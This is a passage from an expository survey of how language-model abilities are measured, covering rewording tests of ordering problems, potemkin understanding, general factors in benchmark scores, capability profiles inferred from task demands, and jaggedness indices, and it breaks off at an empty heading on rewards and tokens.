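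Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so some of this inconsistency would occur even without rewording. To measure this, Jiang and Zhai sent the original problems again, unchanged. Across all sizes, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to 96.4% of the repeated problems and 87.9% of the reworded ones. Shuffling the sentences hardly affected its accuracy, but putting all of them in the converse wording lowered it by about nine more points. The converse wording therefore seems to have caused most of the difference.

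The choice of words also changed which model looked best. Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in the same problems. The table shows the accuracy of six models from OpenAI and Alibaba, averaged over all sizes. The models answered with little or no working space.

| Model | Front/behind, original | Front/behind, reworded | Left/right, original | Left/right, reworded |
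|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 80.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 86.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 70.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 64.2% | 66.1% |

On the original versions, GPT-4.1 fell from second place to fourth, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from third to first. A tester who used only one pair of words would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model is better at ordering. GPT-4.1 also had a strong tendency to say yes with "left" and "right" that did not show up with "front" and "behind". It answered yes to 78% of the original versions, although yes was correct for only half of them. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it was correct on about 99% of the questions where the answer was yes and about 43% of those where it was no.

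GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, did much better when it was set to write more reasoning before answering. With no reasoning, it got 77.1% of the original versions and 82.6% of the reworded ones right, averaged over sizes up to 1,024. At the highest setting, it got 99.9% and 99.4%. With 2,048 people, however, it got 94.0% of the original versions right but only 65.0% of the reworded ones, where guessing would give 50%. None of its answers had been cut off for length.

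Jiang and Zhai warn against blaming this drop on length alone. In GPT-5.4's problems with up to 1,024 people, the program turned around only sentences about the back part of the line, but with 2,048 it turned around sentences chosen at random from the whole line. Randomly placed changes are harder for some models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the reworded versions with up to 1,024 people was 74.9% when the changes were scattered and 82.6% when they were not. The change in placement affected only the reworded versions, so the fall from near perfect to 94.0% on the original ones is better evidence of the effect of length.

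A model can answer correctly without working through the whole line, because the question is always about the people at the two ends, and each of them appears in only one sentence. If a sentence puts Amy in front of Bob and no other sentence mentions Amy, she must be first, and a solver can ignore the rest. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that it can chain a thousand comparisons. A question about two people in the middle of the line would remove this shortcut. Failures are also ambiguous, because a model may be unable to find the right sentence among a thousand, or may find it and misread "behind".

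An earlier version of the program contained an even easier shortcut. Each problem begins with a list of the people's names, and that version printed the names in the order the people stood. When Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on these problems, it got at least 99% right at every size up to 2,048. After they shuffled the list, its accuracy dropped to between 62% and 66%. Testing only on larger problems would have missed the shortcut, because the list revealed the answer at every size.

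The sample problem printed in the paper describes eight people in seven sentences and asks whether Heather is in front of Michelle. One sentence seems to be reversed, and the problem as printed does not give enough information to answer the question. The error is probably limited to this example, since GPT-5.4 could not have got 99.4% of the reworded versions right if many of them had contradicted their answer keys. As with River Crossing, the simplest check is to solve the printed problem by hand.

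Jiang and Zhai repeated the test on a different kind of problem, in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from rules such as "If a and b, then c". With four rules, six of the eight models were fairly consistent across wordings. With 32 rules, all eight scored within four percentage points of guessing on the original wording. The models with a reasoning setting were probably able to make little use of it, so more working space might raise these scores, as it did for ordering.

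The condition requires every answer to be right, so one wrong answer shows that a model fails it, but no finite test can show that a model meets it. If a model got 200 out of 200 problems right, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also wouldn't measure how the model does on sizes or wordings that it left out. Jiang and Zhai accept this, and claim only that success is evidence of competence over the range they tested.

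### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers rarely test students on every size and wording of a problem. They infer from a few correct answers that a student understands the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people but may not work for language models.

People can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone might think a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. All their haikus would be wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question would reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues treat an understanding of a concept as a rule that classifies every possible example as right or wrong. They define a keystone as a smallest set of questions that nobody with a mistaken human understanding would answer entirely correctly. A person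 who answers every question in a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept.

The argument depends on which misunderstandings are possible. If a language model can misunderstand things in ways no person would, it might pass the keystone and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly looked real from the front. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly answered that its own words did not rhyme.

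To measure how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce new examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

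The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of later questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Overall, it was 0.40 for producing examples and 0.40 for editing them. For judging examples, where a guess is right half of the time, the researchers doubled the share so that pure guessing would score 1. The overall rate there was 0.55, which means that the models misjudged about 27% of the examples, a poor result for systems that had just defined the concept.

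A definition alone may be too easy a keystone. Teachers do not assume that a student who can recite the quadratic formula knows how to use it, and a language model has probably seen definitions of these concepts many times. Mancoridis and colleagues added several correct judgements of examples to the keystone, then counted a model as understanding the concept if it got ten further examples right. The larger keystones improved the results only modestly. However, ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each example right would meet it only about 35% of the time.

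Two further tests had the models check their own work. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. In the other, it wrote new questions related to benchmark questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its answers. On the same scale, where 1 means guessing, models averaged 0.22 for contradicting their own examples and 0.62 for misgrading their own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call the second score a lower bound because a model may also approve a wrong answer.

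GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted their own examples most often, but had two of the three lowest error scores when grading their answers. If both scores measured a single lack of understanding, models that did badly on one should tend to do badly on the other. The mismatch suggests that at least some of these errors come from the particular tasks, such as grading, and that the tests do not all measure the same failure of understanding. Freiesleben recommends this kind of check before naming an ability.

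The models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have lower rates. That would not affect the main argument that a few questions are enough only if the tester knows what mistakes the test-taker is likely to make.

### What the failures mean for benchmark scores

Fodor draws a broad conclusion from results like these. In February 2025, he argued that benchmark scores are not a reliable sign of general ability in language models. His argument has four steps:

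1. Developers train and adjust models with benchmarks in mind, so scores can rise without any wider improvement.
2. Few benchmarks come with evidence that a high score predicts success on real tasks.
3. When researchers change a problem slightly or add irrelevant details, models often fail, which shows that they have learned superficial patterns and not the structure of the problem.
4. Reasoning models learn in much the same way, so there is no good reason to expect them to be different.

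His first two steps are well supported. He points out that people who practise for an IQ test score higher, but that their scores then predict less about how they do on other tasks. Developers can fit a model to a test much more thoroughly than a person can practise for one. GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of a set of published physics questions, but only 26% of new ones generated by a program. The new questions may have been harder, but a gap that large makes it risky to rely on the score from the published questions.

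His best evidence for the third step comes from a 2023 experiment with BERT, an older language model. Researchers trained it on logic problems randomly generated by a program, and it solved new problems from the same program almost perfectly. When they drew problems from the same range by a slightly different random method, its accuracy fell, and on the harder problems it did little better than guessing. People could see no overall difference between the two sets, but BERT had learned statistical features that only the first method produced. The researchers identified this shortcut and showed that the model used it, which is much stronger evidence than a low score.

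Much of Fodor's other evidence is weaker, because he tends to take failures at face value. He says that people fail at complex problems because of limits on memory and attention, whereas models fail because they have not learned the structure. But models can also fail because of auxiliary factors, such as a lack of working space. In addition, researchers design many of these problems to be hard for models. A failure on such a problem proves that the model isn't perfectly reliable, but we can't use the failure rate on these problems to estimate how often the model would fail on ordinary ones.

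The fourth step was partly a prediction, and the ordering results count against it. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time with no reasoning and 99.4% at the highest setting, with up to 1,024 people. If reasoning models had only learned to imitate familiar solutions, reasoning might have raised its score on the usual wording without making it more consistent across wordings. Its method worked with both wordings, but it may have used the shortcut about the people at the ends of the line, so this doesn't show that it learned to order people in general.

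Fodor gives good reasons not to infer a general ability from a benchmark score alone, though the score can still predict success on further questions from the same source. Tests that vary a problem's size and wording can provide some of the evidence needed for broader conclusions, but they are benchmarks too. Jiang and Zhai warn that developers who know how a program generates a test's problems could train models to do well on that test, and Fodor's first objection would then apply to Jiang and Zhai's test as well.

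### Whether people would pass

Jiang and Zhai did not give their problems to people. Mancoridis and colleagues did not report how often people who can define a concept fail to use it, though they gave examples of errors they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Without human results, it is hard to know whether a failure is peculiar to models.

Taken literally, the requirement that every answer be right would exclude almost everyone. A careful person who answers each ordering problem correctly 99% of the time would have about a 2% chance of getting all 400 problems right in the 200 pairs at a single size. With 1,024 people in the line, many of us would give up before finishing, and someone who lost their place among a thousand sentences would still know what "in front of" means.

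Jiang and Zhai base their approach on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, but that distinction allows for cases like this one. Their condition is better understood as a standard of reliability. A model that fails it is not fully reliable at ordering, but may still have the underlying knowledge. Psychologists have long used specially designed problems to study errors in human reasoning, and Fodor himself likens these problems to the tests that cause language models to make mistakes. Few people conclude from the human errors that humans cannot reason, so similar errors do not by themselves show that models can't.

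The pattern of errors may be more informative than whether there are any. A person who knows the rule but is careless should make scattered mistakes, and most should disappear when the person has more time or a pencil. GPT-5.4's errors on lines of up to 1,024 people fit this description, because they mostly disappeared when it could write out its reasoning. GPT-4.1's tendency to answer yes when the problem used "left" and "right" fits less well, because careless mistakes should not favour one answer so strongly.

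Human limits are also a poor excuse for failures on small problems. With eight people in the line, GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning gave the same answer to both versions in only 69% of pairs. Most adults who could reread the seven sentences would probably do much better. Researchers could test this by giving people and models the same short problems in both wordings, with and without room to write, and comparing how often each gets both versions right. Models could then be judged against a human success rate instead of perfection. If people also did worse with "behind" than with "in front of", the comparison would show how much of the models' difficulty comes from the wording.

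## Patterns of scores across many tasks and many models

Varying a single task shows how far a model's success extends within one family of tasks, but not whether a model that puts people in the right order will also add correctly or write working programs. To find out, researchers collect many models' scores on many tests and check which scores rise and fall together. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest, a single score is evidence about the others, and the models may differ in some general ability.

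The method comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on quite different ones. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explained this. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many populations, but they still disagree about whether g is something in the mind that causes the scores or only a useful summary of them.

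### How factor analysis works

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise or fall together. It is 1 if the scores form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, −1 if they form a falling straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Suppose 20 models take five tests. A researcher puts the scores on a common scale so that each test counts equally, then finds the weighted total of the five scores that varies most from model to model. This total is the first principal component. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first component of k tests accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance (how much the models' scores differ). For five tests, that is 20% if the tests are unrelated, 60% if r is 0.5 and 90% if r is 0.875.

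Factor analysis, a related method, treats each score as the sum of a part that depends on a factor shared by several tests and a part specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor explains why the tests correlate, the correlation between any two should equal the product of their loadings. For example, a coding test with a loading of 0.9 and a mathematics test with a loading of 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. When one factor accounts for much of the variation in scores on many tests, researchers call it a general factor.

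Factor analysis alone can't establish that such a factor causes the scores, because it uses only the correlations between them, and several different causes can produce the same correlations. Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that designers of psychological tests often think of what they measure as the cause of the scores, just as the length of a table causes the reading on a ruler.

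### General factors in benchmark scores

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac later analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). They preferred to call it achievement because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Both results can be right. In a leading theory of human abilities, several broad abilities correlate with one another, and a general factor summarises what they share.

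*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. If one factor is enough to explain these scores, every pair of benchmarks should correlate at about 0.63 or more.

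Krakauer reports an even larger share. He analysed the 19 models that had scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. A principal component usually accounts for slightly more variance than a factor, but the choice of models probably matters more. Krakauer's models ranged from Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, to much stronger systems such as OpenAI's o1-preview. Any two tests will correlate strongly across such a group if newer models do better on both.

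To remove this effect, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below that trend. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Progress over time therefore explains some of the pattern, but models that scored well for their date on one benchmark also tended to do so on the others.

The "fall" in his title is a drop in the first component's share, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers' growing specialisation, but seven models are very few for such a comparison. Higher scores could also explain it. The average rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores bunch together as they approach the maximum, which can lower correlations even if no developer specialises.

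The same problem affects his most striking exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. Krakauer suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in this part of the study. If the correlation was calculated from those nine, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.64 to 0.69, so the true value could be strongly positive. MMLU-Pro is also fairly new, so the models with both scores were probably recent ones with similar, high scores on HumanEval.

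Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities. He subtracted the first component from each model's scores and found that the remainders correlated negatively in seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.24. He concludes that models partly trade ability at some tasks for ability at others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, so his average is no evidence of a trade-off.

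### What a general factor implies for basic tasks

The correlation between scores on two tasks measures whether models that do better than others on one task also tend to do better on the other, regardless of how well they do overall. If every model's addition score fell by 20 percentage points, the correlation between addition and coding would stay the same. A general factor therefore suggests that a model that is better than most at coding is also better than most at mathematics. It doesn't show that a model that solves olympiad problems can add reliably, because even the best model at addition might be unreliable.

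The factor also describes only the tests that went into it, and the ten benchmarks in the analysis of 156 models contain few tasks that most people would find easy. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use with people. A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, but scores on picture versions of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09. In these puzzles, the solver sees a grid of nine cells with one missing, works out the rule and picks the missing cell from eight options. GPT-5 solved about 28% of the picture versions and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B about 49%, while people average 81%.

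With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is too uncertain to show that the two abilities are unrelated. Still, the models' benchmark averages were poor predictors of these results, and every model scored far below the human average on a task that needs no specialist knowledge.

### A study that found weak correlations

*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence for a general factor. It tested 304 models in Chinese on 22 kinds of task, from fields such as law, finance, medicine, reasoning and tool use, and concluded that performance in one field is a poor predictor of performance in another. Its main evidence is an average correlation of 0.26 between the 22 kinds of task, which it reports as an index of 0.74 (1 minus the average correlation). With a correlation of 0.26, using one score to predict another would reduce the typical error by only about 3%.

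The choice of statistic accounts for part of the conflict. If 22 tests have an average correlation of 0.26, their first principal component must account for at least 29% of the variance, compared with under 5% if the tests were uncorrelated. One narrow test can therefore be a poor guide to another even though there is a general factor, because the factor combines information from all 22. But the loadings in the analysis of 156 models imply an average correlation of about 0.75, and the choice of statistic can't explain that gap.

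Tests also correlate less when the models are close in ability. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.87 across a varied group. If a researcher keeps only models whose scores on the first test vary a third as much, the correlation drops to about 0.5. This could help explain why Krakauer's correlations are so high, since the models in that group span a period of rapid progress. It is a weaker explanation for the low correlations in ReLE, whose models ranged from under 7 billion to over 100 billion parameters.

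Other results in ReLE suggest that the fields have more in common than the index implies. Fang and colleagues grouped the tasks into seven domains and reported how much the commercial models' scores varied in each. The overall score matches the plain average of the seven. If the domains correlated at 0.26 on average, the standard deviation of the overall scores would be about 5.6 points. The reported figure is 7.6, which implies an average correlation of about 0.6. Domains should correlate more than single tasks do, because averaging several tasks removes some of the peculiarities of each, but this may not explain the whole gap.

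The paper also reports a correlation of 0.26 between professional and general domains, and of 0.54 to 0.61 among professional ones. If 0.26 is also the average over all pairs, the remaining pairs must average less than 0.26. The test items in the paper's table add up to 175,971, but the text gives a total of 207,843. The exact value of the index may therefore be unreliable.

Fang and colleagues also showed that a model's rank depends on how much weight each field gets. When they switched between weightings that favoured general, professional or reasoning tasks, a model's rank varied by 11.4 places on average, compared with about five on older Chinese benchmarks. A shift of that size could matter to a company choosing among the top 20 models, but it is less than 4% of the full ranking of 304. Rankings would change much more if the fields had little in common, although the overlap between the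 weightings also limits the change.

Some of the unevenness also comes from auxiliary factors. Models trained specifically as agents scored 74.8 on tool use, compared with 62.4 for commercial models. Fang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test's format, which the agents had practised and the commercial models often failed to follow. Such differences lower the correlation between tool use and other tests without showing a difference in underlying ability. ReLE gives a good reason to look at separate scores before choosing a model for a particular job, but it is weak evidence against a general factor.

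### Why a general factor need not be a general mechanism

One factor could explain every difference between models even if each model used different mechanisms for different tasks. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Scale may have the same effect on language models. If a model used entirely separate parts of its network for coding and for recalling history, and a larger network improved both, then larger models would do better at both, and an analysis of their scores would find a general factor.

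A general factor can also appear without a common cause such as age or scale. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that mental tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small, unrelated abilities. If there are 1,000 such abilities and each test uses a random 750 of them equally, any two tests will share about three quarters of the abilities they use, so their scores will correlate at about 0.75. That is close to the average correlation in the analysis of 156 models, even though none of the abilities in this example is general.

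Counting models can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Statistical tests usually treat models as independent, like people picked at random from a population. Krakauer points out that they are not, because developers build each model to improve on earlier ones and train them on overlapping collections of web text. More than half of the 39 models in his full data set came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten versions of one company's model probably share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so they provide much less evidence than ten models that different companies developed separately.

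Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at. Preparing a model for the popular mathematics, coding and science tests may raise all three scores together, in which case the general factor would partly measure how much effort each company put into benchmarks.

These alternatives don't rule out a general ability. Krakauer's correction for release date shows that progress over time is not the whole explanation. But companies often release large and small models in the same month, so the correction does not remove the effect of scale.

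### Separating ability from size

Kearns (2025) tried to separate ability from size in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns argues that earlier factor analyses, including those of Burnell and of Ilić and Gignac, ignored the number of parameters in each model, so the abilities they identified partly reflected size. Computer scientists had developed another approach from scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its scale. They extracted principal components from benchmark scores and used these in place of size to predict performance on new tasks. Kearns argues that this approach treats accidental features of the benchmarks as part of a model's ability because it doesn't account for measurement error.

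Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. A model's size helps determine several abilities, and these abilities determine its scores, apart from some measurement error in each test. Suppose two models do equally well on several arithmetic tests, but one has 7 billion parameters and the other has 70 billion. Their estimated arithmetic ability would be roughly the same, but the smaller model would be much better than expected for its size. If one of the tests had errors in its answer key, the other tests would limit the effect on the estimate.

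Kearns applied all three methods to a large set of results from Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. The new model fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the method based on scaling laws. The predictions are more persuasive than the fit, because a model can fit existing scores well by matching noise in them, which does not help it predict new ones.

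The disappearance of the general factor in Kearns's analysis suggests that it mostly reflected model size, but doesn't show whether a larger model gains one general ability or many separate ones. If a larger model reasons better about everything, size is a cause of general ability, and accounting for size first will remove most of the evidence of that ability from the scores.

The method also requires the parameter count of every model. Krakauer found this number for only 13 of his 39 models, so researchers can't yet apply the method to many leading commercial systems.

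### Inferring abilities from what each task demands

Factor analysis needs scores from many models and shows how each one compares with the others, but someone who wants to use a particular model needs to know what that model can do. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only one system's results and a description of what each task demands.

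Suppose a robot has to remember where an object is and then find its way there. Each task demands a certain level of memory and of navigation, and the robot succeeds only if it has enough of both. It attempts three tasks:

| Memory demand | Navigation demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Pass |
| 1 | 3 | Fail |
| 2 | 2 | Fail |

The pass shows that the robot's memory is at least 3 and its navigation at least 1. Both tasks it failed demand less memory than the one it passed, so poor memory can't explain either failure. It failed a task that demanded navigation of 2, so its navigation is between 1 and 2. We can predict that it will pass a task with a memory demand of 2 and a navigation demand of 1, and fail any task with a navigation demand of 2 or more. We can't predict what it will do when the memory demand is 4. We couldn't have inferred any of this from its overall score of one out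 of three.

If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, only the total demand would matter. The three tasks would then be equally hard, because each pair of demands adds up to 4, and the robot should have passed or failed all three. Luck could still explain the results, since a robot with a one-in-three chance of passing each task would produce this pattern about 15% of the time. Researchers therefore need many tasks with different combinations of demands.

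Burden and colleagues allow for luck by replacing the sharp limits with probabilities. The chance of meeting a demand rises gradually as the ability increases relative to the demand, and when a task needs several abilities, they multiply the chances. A system with a 90% chance of seeing an object and a 60% chance of reaching it would succeed 54% of the time, before allowing for random error. They start with a wide range of possible abilities and use Bayes' rule to find which best explain the successes and failures.

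The researchers first applied the method to 68 programs from a competition in which each program controls a simulated animal that searches for a reward. From 69 tasks, they estimated how well each program could see small rewards and reach distant ones. They then left out a fifth of the tasks, repeated the analysis, and predicted the results on the omitted tasks. For programs that succeeded on between 20% and 70% of tasks, these predictions were better than those based on overall success rate alone.

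Nobody knew the programs' true abilities, so the researchers split into two teams for a second test. One team invented 30 simulated agents with known abilities, and the other tried to work out those abilities from the agents' scores. The tasks tested object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when hidden. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and did particularly well with agents that had object permanence but failed for some other reason.

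The method did not detect agents that used shortcuts, such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also gave wrong results for an agent that had object permanence mainly in tasks with cups. The task descriptions omitted which tasks used cups, so the results indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which were only in the tasks without cups.

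### Rating the demands of ordinary test questions

In the simulated tasks, the researchers could measure features such as the distance to the reward, but most benchmark questions come without such measurements. Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe, a method in which experts write a scale for each ability and a language model uses the scales to rate what each question demands. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026) combines this method with Burden and colleagues' approach. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, who wrote the paper, compare an AI system to a high jumper. Knowing that she can clear two metres lets us predict her next jump much better than knowing only that she cleared 85% of the bars she attempted.

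Prunty and colleagues wrote scales from 0 to 5 for 18 abilities, including working memory and social understanding, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash use them to rate about 19,500 questions. They dropped two abilities because the two raters did not agree well enough on them. Many of the other 16 were hard to tell apart, since questions that demanded a lot of one tended to demand a lot of another. In the robot example, if every task had demanded equal levels of memory and navigation, no failure could have shown which of the two the robot lacked. The researchers therefore merged the 16 abilities into eight.

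They also dropped the assumption that a system must meet every demand, and used an adjustable rule instead. For each ability that a question needs, the margin m is the system's ability minus the demand. The rule combines the margins into z = −(1/τ) ln(average of e^(−τm)), and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), leaving aside a constant that applies to all questions. The larger τ is, the less strengths make up for weaknesses. For a system with a margin of +2 on memory and −2 on navigation, the chance of success is 50% when τ is close to 0, because the margins cancel out. It falls to 21% when τ is 1, and to 12% when τ is very large and only the lowest margin matters.

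The questions limit what such a profile can show. No question demanded level 5 of any of the eight merged abilities, and few demanded level 4, so the results can show that a strong system has at least a certain level of an ability but not how far above that level it is. Language is also hard to measure, because almost every question demanded a low level of it.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and found larger differences between abilities than between families of models. Factor analysis would miss a weakness that all models share, because correlations ignore average levels. The researchers also asked 410 employees to rate how important each ability was to their jobs, and gave each system a score that counted the more important abilities more heavily. The employees did not rate how much of each ability their jobs require, so the scores can help a company choose which system to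 try first, but they do not give the probability that it will do the job well.

A profile can predict failures only if the list of demands includes whatever causes them. The scales of Prunty and colleagues describe demands in terms of human abilities, but language models sometimes fail for reasons a person would not think of. For example, GPT-4.1 did much worse on Jiang and Zhai's original ordering problems when they used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind". A rater would probably give both versions the same ratings, and a profile based on them would predict the same accuracy for both.

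## Uneven profiles and how people misread them

A language model can solve competition mathematics and still miscount the letters in a word. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define a model as jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the typical human one. By this definition, a model that was better or worse than people by the same margin at every task would not be jagged.

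Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind trace the idea of uneven AI profiles to Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for perception, which people find effortless. In 2020 the developers of GPT-3 found that it could do complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

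Most inferences from basic tasks depend on knowing which abilities go together. We learned which ones do from other people, so the more jagged a model's abilities are, the more that experience will mislead us about it.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose an index of jaggedness. For each test, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. The result, z, is how many standard deviations the model scores above or below the average person. They limit z to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme score can't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of a model's z values across all the tests.

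Their worked example uses two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

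Gemini 2.5 Pro has an average z of 0.49 and an index of 1.50. With only two tests, the index is always half the distance between the two z values. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro is more capable, with an average of 1.38, and less jagged, with an index of 0.91. Its index is lower because it improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tests are too few to measure how jagged a model is. If they had replaced the puzzles with a second mathematics competition on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a z-score of 1.99, the model's index would have been 0.

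The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The AIME figures describe people who entered a difficult competition, while the puzzle figures describe a broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would make its index 2.01.

Part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may come from the tests themselves. The AIME has only 15 questions, so the highest possible z is 2.50, compared with 1.57 on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.2 out of 15 in mathematics, so its successor had little room to improve there but a lot on the puzzles. Any model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however differently it might perform on harder questions of each kind.

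An index of 0 is also a strange standard for "human", because no individual scores 0. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individuals are uneven too, which is why they compare models with group averages. But we can estimate how unusual a model's unevenness would be in a person. If the two skills were unrelated in people and both followed a normal distribution, about 3% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 20% at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro. If the skills correlated at 0.5, the figures would be about 0.3% and 7%. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.91 on two tests would therefore be only moderately unusual for a person.

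A more useful index would need many tests, and researchers would have to agree on how to choose them. Morris and colleagues discuss three lists they could draw from: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, and the tasks for which people actually use AI. A list of cognitive abilities can be short, since psychologists usually distinguish ten to twenty broad ones, but it might omit abilities that people lack. A list of practical skills can have thousands of entries. How uneven a model looks could depend on which list researchers use.

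### Chess and the training data

The most obvious cause of unevenness is the training data. A model trained on a lot of text about one subject and little about another will probably do better at the first. When a new model is also larger than the old one, people can easily mistake an improvement that came from particular data for an effect of scale.

Chess may be an example. In an interview transcribed in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy recalls that people noticed GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and that some of them attributed this to general progress. He believes the real reason was that someone at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess data to GPT-4's training text.

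OpenAI has confirmed part of this. According to a December 2023 OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's training data included records of chess games, all by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800. Elo ratings measure chess strength by results against other players, and 1800 is a strong amateur level. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of games or compare GPT-4's data with GPT-3.5's, so it doesn't show that these games caused the improvement.

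Chess data alone can be enough to teach a much smaller model to play. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained a language model with 50 million parameters from scratch on nothing but records of chess games. GPT-3 had 3,500 times as many parameters. Within a day, the model played at an Elo rating of 1300 and 99.8% of its moves were legal, and after a few more days it reached 1500. An observer who sees a language model play reasonable chess should therefore not infer that it is large or that it has any general ability to reason.

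Whether GPT-4 plays chess better than GPT-3.5 depends on the version of GPT-3.5. *rauno's shortform*, an online forum post, describes a test in which the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. A version of GPT-3.5 called GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did far better than any of the others. It also beat GPT-4 in many games, often because GPT-4 proposed an illegal move. According to the post, GPT models seem to play worse after developers train them on human ratings to be better at conversation, though better prompts might recover some of the loss.

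These results also count against the view that chess ability simply grows with general ability, since the more advanced model should then have won. They don't show whether added data caused GPT-4's improvement. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the chess games and comparing how well each version plays. Karvonen's experiment shows what a model can learn from the games, but not how well GPT-4 would have played without them.

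### Rewards and tokens

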